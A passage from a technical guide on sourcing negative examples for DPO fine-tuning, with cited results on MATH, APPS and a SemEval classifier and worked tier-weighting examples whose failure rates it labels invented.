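None of these methods is enough if the test prompts are harder. They show how a model fails on new prompts from the training source, but those prompts have the same mix of difficulty as the training prompts. In Sun and colleagues' experiments on MATH, DPO on easy problems lowered the failure rate by at least 10 points on easy problems but by little more than 1 point on hard ones.

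In *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) had mixed results on harder tests. They trained models on pairs from about 9,000 maths problems, which they describe as relatively simple. On Odyssey-MATH, a competition-level benchmark, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model improved from 45.7% to 49.4%, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model went from 60.4% to 60.0%. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems, the models still solved four and seven respectively, though a test this small could only have revealed a large improvement.

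The most direct remedy is to add harder prompts that have known answers and don't appear in the test split. If the model never solves some of them, the developer also needs reference solutions to use as the chosen responses.

#### More samples from hard prompts

A developer who can't get new prompts can draw more responses to the hard prompts already in the training split. This takes little effort, but the extra pairs may be of lower quality. Xu and colleagues normally drew five solutions to each problem. When they drew more, they could pair a right solution with a wrong one for more problems, but training on the larger set gave worse results with both a Qwen2 and a Llama 3.1 model.

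They suggest that the extra problems were "extreme" ones, which the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. The arithmetic supports this. A problem with a 50% failure rate has a 94% chance of producing both right and wrong solutions in five attempts, so further attempts add few such problems. For a problem with a 95% or 5% failure rate, the chance rises from 23% in five attempts to 64% in 20.

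Labelling errors could also contribute. A rare "correct" solution to a problem the model almost always fails is more likely to have reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, and a rare "failure" on a problem it almost always solves is more likely to be a grading error. The experiment added both kinds of problem at once, so it doesn't show that hard problems in particular make bad training data. A developer could test this with two separate runs, one without the prompts the model nearly always fails and one without those it nearly always solves.

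### Constructed errors

A developer can also create negatives by putting errors into correct answers. This works even for prompts the model never fails, and it lets the developer choose the type of error.

Xu and colleagues had a model edit its own correct maths solutions one step at a time. It might replace a number, swap two terms or delete part of a calculation, changing only about ten tokens in each step. They then used DPO to compare each edited step with the original, given the same preceding steps, alongside ordinary pairs of complete solutions. Pairs this similar can lower the probability of the correct response as well, so they added a term to the loss that raises this probability again whenever it falls below its starting value. Accuracy with Qwen2 7B was as follows:

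| Pairs used in training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 52.2% |
| Sampled solutions only | 88.3% | 58.2% |
| Edited steps only | 88.0% | 58.1% |
| Both | 88.4% | 59.9% |

The edited steps alone worked about as well as the model's real failures. Using both added 1.7 points on MATH, but also doubled the number of pairs.

The type of error matters too. According to an analysis with GPT-4o, about three quarters of the model's errors on MATH were small slips of the kinds Xu and colleagues inserted. Training on both sets of pairs reduced substitution errors and missing terms, while ordinary DPO did not. But other errors, mainly misunderstandings of the problem or concept, became more common with both methods. The AIME results fit this pattern, since Xu and colleagues believe models fail those problems for reasons other than small slips.

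A random mixture of inserted errors gave 59.9% on MATH, while mixtures dominated by one error type gave 58.6% to 59.0%. These differences are small, but they don't support concentrating on the most common error.

For APPS, a developer could edit correct competition programs, for example by changing a loop boundary or removing a special case, and run the test cases to confirm that each edited program fails. One edit for each of the 361 competition problems would produce at most 361 negatives. But if the model fails these problems mainly because it chooses the wrong algorithm, correcting wrong loop boundaries won't help much.

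In *SeaPO*, Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested constructed errors on a wider range of tasks. They had models insert factual mistakes, faulty logic or invented information into good responses from UltraFeedback, a collection of 64,000 prompts with four responses each. They trained with KTO, a method that learns from individual responses labelled good or bad rather than pairs. For comparison, they also trained on UltraFeedback's own lower-rated responses.

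| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 7B: before | Ordinary negatives | Constructed errors | Llama 3 8B: before | Ordinary negatives | Constructed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 47.2% | 46.8% | 56.5% | 28.0% | 28.1% | 25.8% |
| GSM8K | 72.5% | 73.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 75.3% | 72.2% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 67.5% | 59.4% | 67.0% | 68.5% | 67.6% | 62.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 42.4% | 51.0% | 60.2% | 36.2% | 38.9% | 55.0% |

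Constructed errors helped both models on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model chooses true answers over common falsehoods. They helped Qwen on maths but harmed Llama. Averaging over all benchmarks would hide Llama's losses, because its large gain on TruthfulQA outweighs them.

#### Negatives from a weaker model

A weaker model makes more errors, especially on hard prompts, and can supply many negatives quickly. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* took negatives from such a model to train others to compare two texts and extract the statements that agree, conflict or appear in only one of them. The chosen response was the reference answer. The negative was a response from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model or, if that model had made no suitable error, a slightly altered reference answer.

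The altered answers kept the original structure, and their errors came from the same two texts. About half of all the negatives replaced correct items with an equal number of incorrect ones, so that the trained model couldn't tell good answers from bad ones by their length. Despite this care, DPO gave poor results on conflicting statements. In three of the four trained models, it scored lower than simply prompting the model. For Qwen3 8B, the scores (F1, out of 100) were:

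| Method | Agreeing statements | Conflicting statements |
|---|---|---|
| Best prompt, no training | 40.7 | 22.7 |
| SFT on reference answers | 60.0 | 50.8 |
| DPO | 46.3 | 18.6 |

The paper suggests this may be because the two responses in a pair differed in only a few items, which gave a weak training signal. Another possible reason is that the negatives were off-policy, since none came from the model being trained. The paper reports no DPO run that used the model's own failures as negatives, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

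### Dividing the negatives among the tiers

The APPS example shows how few negatives may remain after a developer has dealt with both causes. The problem counts are real, but every failure rate is invented. If the developer draws one response to each of the 5,000 training problems, the fine-tuned model would fail on about 150, while cross-fitting would give 397 failures. The predicted shares in the table come from reweighting the tiers to match the test mix.

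| Tier | Failures of the fine-tuned model | Failures by cross-fitting | Share of cross-fitted failures | Predicted share of test failures | Matched set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 26 | 53 | 13% | 3% | 7 |
| Interview | 80 | 200 | 50% | 42% | 108 |
| Competition | 43 | 144 | 36% | 56% | 144 |
| **All** | **150** | **397** | | | **259** |

Cross-fitting more than doubles the number of negatives, but only 36% of them come from competition problems, which are predicted to account for 56% of failures on the test mix. To match that share without new samples, the developer has to keep all 144 competition failures and discard 138 of the others, which leaves 259 negatives.

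Drawing a second response to each competition problem would require 361 more responses and bring the competition failures to about 289. The developer could then build a matched set of 480, with 13 introductory, 200 interview and 267 competition failures. However, many of the new failures would be on the same problems as before, so the set would be less varied than its size suggests.

The developer could also keep all 397 pairs and give each one a weight in the loss:

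$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\sum_i \omega_{t(i)}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO},i}}{\sum_i \omega_{t(i)}}, \qquad \omega_t = \frac{w_t}{v_t}$$

Here $t(i)$ is the tier of pair $i$, $w_t$ is that tier's share of the target prompts and $v_t$ is its share of the training split. The weights are 0.38 for introductory problems, 1.5 for interview problems and 2.77 for competition problems, which give each tier its predicted share of the total. Unequal weights make a sample less informative by reducing its effective size, commonly measured as $(\sum\omega)^2/\sum\omega^2$, which is about 331 here. By that measure, weighting loses less than cutting the set to 259.

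The 56% target is uncertain because the test failure rate in the example was 3.6 points higher than reweighting predicted. Competition problems would account for 64% of test failures if all the additional failures were on them, and 44% if none were.

#### Testing whether matching helps

Matching makes sense if a pair from one tier mainly prevents failures in the same tier, and if pairs from every tier are equally useful. Neither may be true. An interview failure may be easier to correct than a competition failure, and its correction may also help with competition problems. Discarding a third of the pairs also has a cost. The developer can find out by training three versions of the model:

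- one on all 397 pairs
- one on the 259 matched pairs
- one on 259 pairs chosen at random from the 397, of which about 94 would be competition failures

The two smaller sets have the same number of pairs, so comparing them shows the effect of the mix. Comparing the random set with the full set shows the effect of having fewer pairs.

The differences between versions may be small. If two versions get different results on 100 of 1,000 development problems, the 95% margin of error on the difference in their failure rates is about 2 percentage points. Training each version several times would show how much of the difference comes from randomness in training.

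### More pairs can exchange one error for another

The polarising-text classifier in *BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9* shows why the total number of errors isn't enough. DPO with 721 pairs cut the share of polarising posts the classifier missed from 30% to 12%, but raised the share of non-polarising posts it wrongly flagged from 15% to 30%. Total errors fell from 295 to 287 with 330 pairs, but rose to 338 with 721.

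The macro-F1 score was 0.780 before DPO, 0.789 after training on 330 pairs and 0.764 after training on 721. The smaller set gives the best score, but the team considers a miss more harmful than a false alarm. The version trained on 721 pairs makes 68 fewer misses and 119 more false alarms than the one trained on 330, so it is the best of the three if a miss is more than 1.75 times as harmful as a false alarm.

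The team attributes the lower score to noise in the pairs. That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because the team got the 330 pairs by removing duplicates from the 721 and filtering by length, which changed both the number of pairs and their quality. Training on a random 330 of the 721 would have separated the two effects.

The balance between types of error could also explain the result. The team ranked correct answers above false alarms and false alarms above misses, but a single post can't produce both kinds of error, because only polarising posts can be missed and only other posts can be wrongly flagged. The balance therefore depends on how many pairs come from each kind of post. If most of the 721 pairs came from polarising posts, training on them would have made the model flag more posts in general.

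The pairs may also have exaggerated how often the model makes each error. To get more varied responses, the team used one prompt that encouraged the model to call a post polarising and another that encouraged the opposite. The model may rarely make some of the resulting errors with its normal prompt.

### A development set from the target source

Taking negatives from the test split would turn it into training data. Using the split only to set the weights causes a less obvious version of the same problem. If the developer sees many failures on competition problems in the test results, raises the weight of those problems and tests again, the second score partly reflects an adjustment to that test set. Three weights carry much less information about the test set than thousands of answers do, but the developer can't measure how much they have inflated the score without another test set.

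A developer can safely use the published number of test problems in each tier to predict the test failure rate, because these counts contain no information about the model's failures. Using them to decide what to train on is harder to defend, because that tunes the model to the make-up of one benchmark. A separate development set from the target source can supply the tier weights instead, and it also shows differences within tiers that the published counts don't.

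For APPS, the developer could collect new problems from the same websites. If that isn't possible, they could permanently move some test problems to a development set before looking at any results. Suppose they move 2,000 of the 5,000 at random and divide them into two halves:

- **For training decisions.** At the invented failure rate of 18.0%, one response to each of 1,000 problems gives about 180 failures. These show each tier's share of failures, with a margin of about 7 points for competition problems. The developer can also use them as negatives, and they come from the right source.
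- **For comparing versions.** The other 1,000 problems show which set of negatives works best. The developer never trains on them.

The remaining 3,000 problems are enough to measure the final failure rate to within about 1.4 points. The developer should report that the score comes from a reduced test set.

The development set has to be large enough for the decisions that depend on it. The SemEval team's DPO training raised accuracy on the official development set from 78.1% to 80.0%, but that set had only 160 posts, so the gain was three posts. After the competition, the team compared further versions on the official test set. The best of these scores is probably a little higher than the same model would get on new posts.

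### Checks after training

A developer should compare the model before and after DPO on development problems it hasn't trained on, with the same sampling settings and grader, and look at each tier separately. The invented rates below show why:

| | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 2% | 3% |
| Interview | 10% | 9% |
| Competition | 40% | 34% |
| **Average, training mix** | **7.9%** | **7.6%** |
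| **Average, test mix** | **14.4%** | **12.8%** |

With the training mix, DPO seems to have done almost nothing. With the test mix, it prevents about a ninth of the failures, although the model fails 50% more often on introductory problems. The developer needs many problems in each tier to confirm changes like these. If the two versions differ on 20% of competition problems, a margin of error of 6 percentage points requires about 210 competition problems. The development set can include extra competition problems as long as the developer reweights the tiers when averaging.

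Reading a sample of the remaining failures in each tier can show whether the type of error has changed. A programming model might make fewer small slips but choose the wrong algorithm more often, much as Xu and colleagues' models misunderstood more problems after training. For a classifier, the developer should count misses and false alarms separately.

It is also worth training another copy of the model by SFT on the chosen responses alone, because if that copy does as well, the negatives added nothing. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared DPO with SFT on seven benchmarks using Qwen3 4B. Their negatives were random wrong labels for multiple-choice tasks and, for maths and trivia questions, empty responses, which contain no particular error to correct. Average accuracy still rose from 78.2% to 81.3% with DPO, but SFT on the same correct answers reached 82.0%.

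Xie and colleagues also measured whether the models' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For GSM8K, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

| | Average accuracy | Average AUROC | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K AUROC |
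|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 78.2% | 0.806 | 92.5% | 0.773 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 93.8% | 0.629 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 94.6% | 0.897 |

After DPO, the model was slightly more accurate on GSM8K, but its confidence predicted which answers were wrong much less well. A developer who uses confidence to estimate failure rates, or to decide which answers a person should check, needs to re-measure how well it predicts errors after every round of DPO. It helps to measure this by tier, because a model's confidence can remain reliable on easy problems while becoming too high on hard ones.
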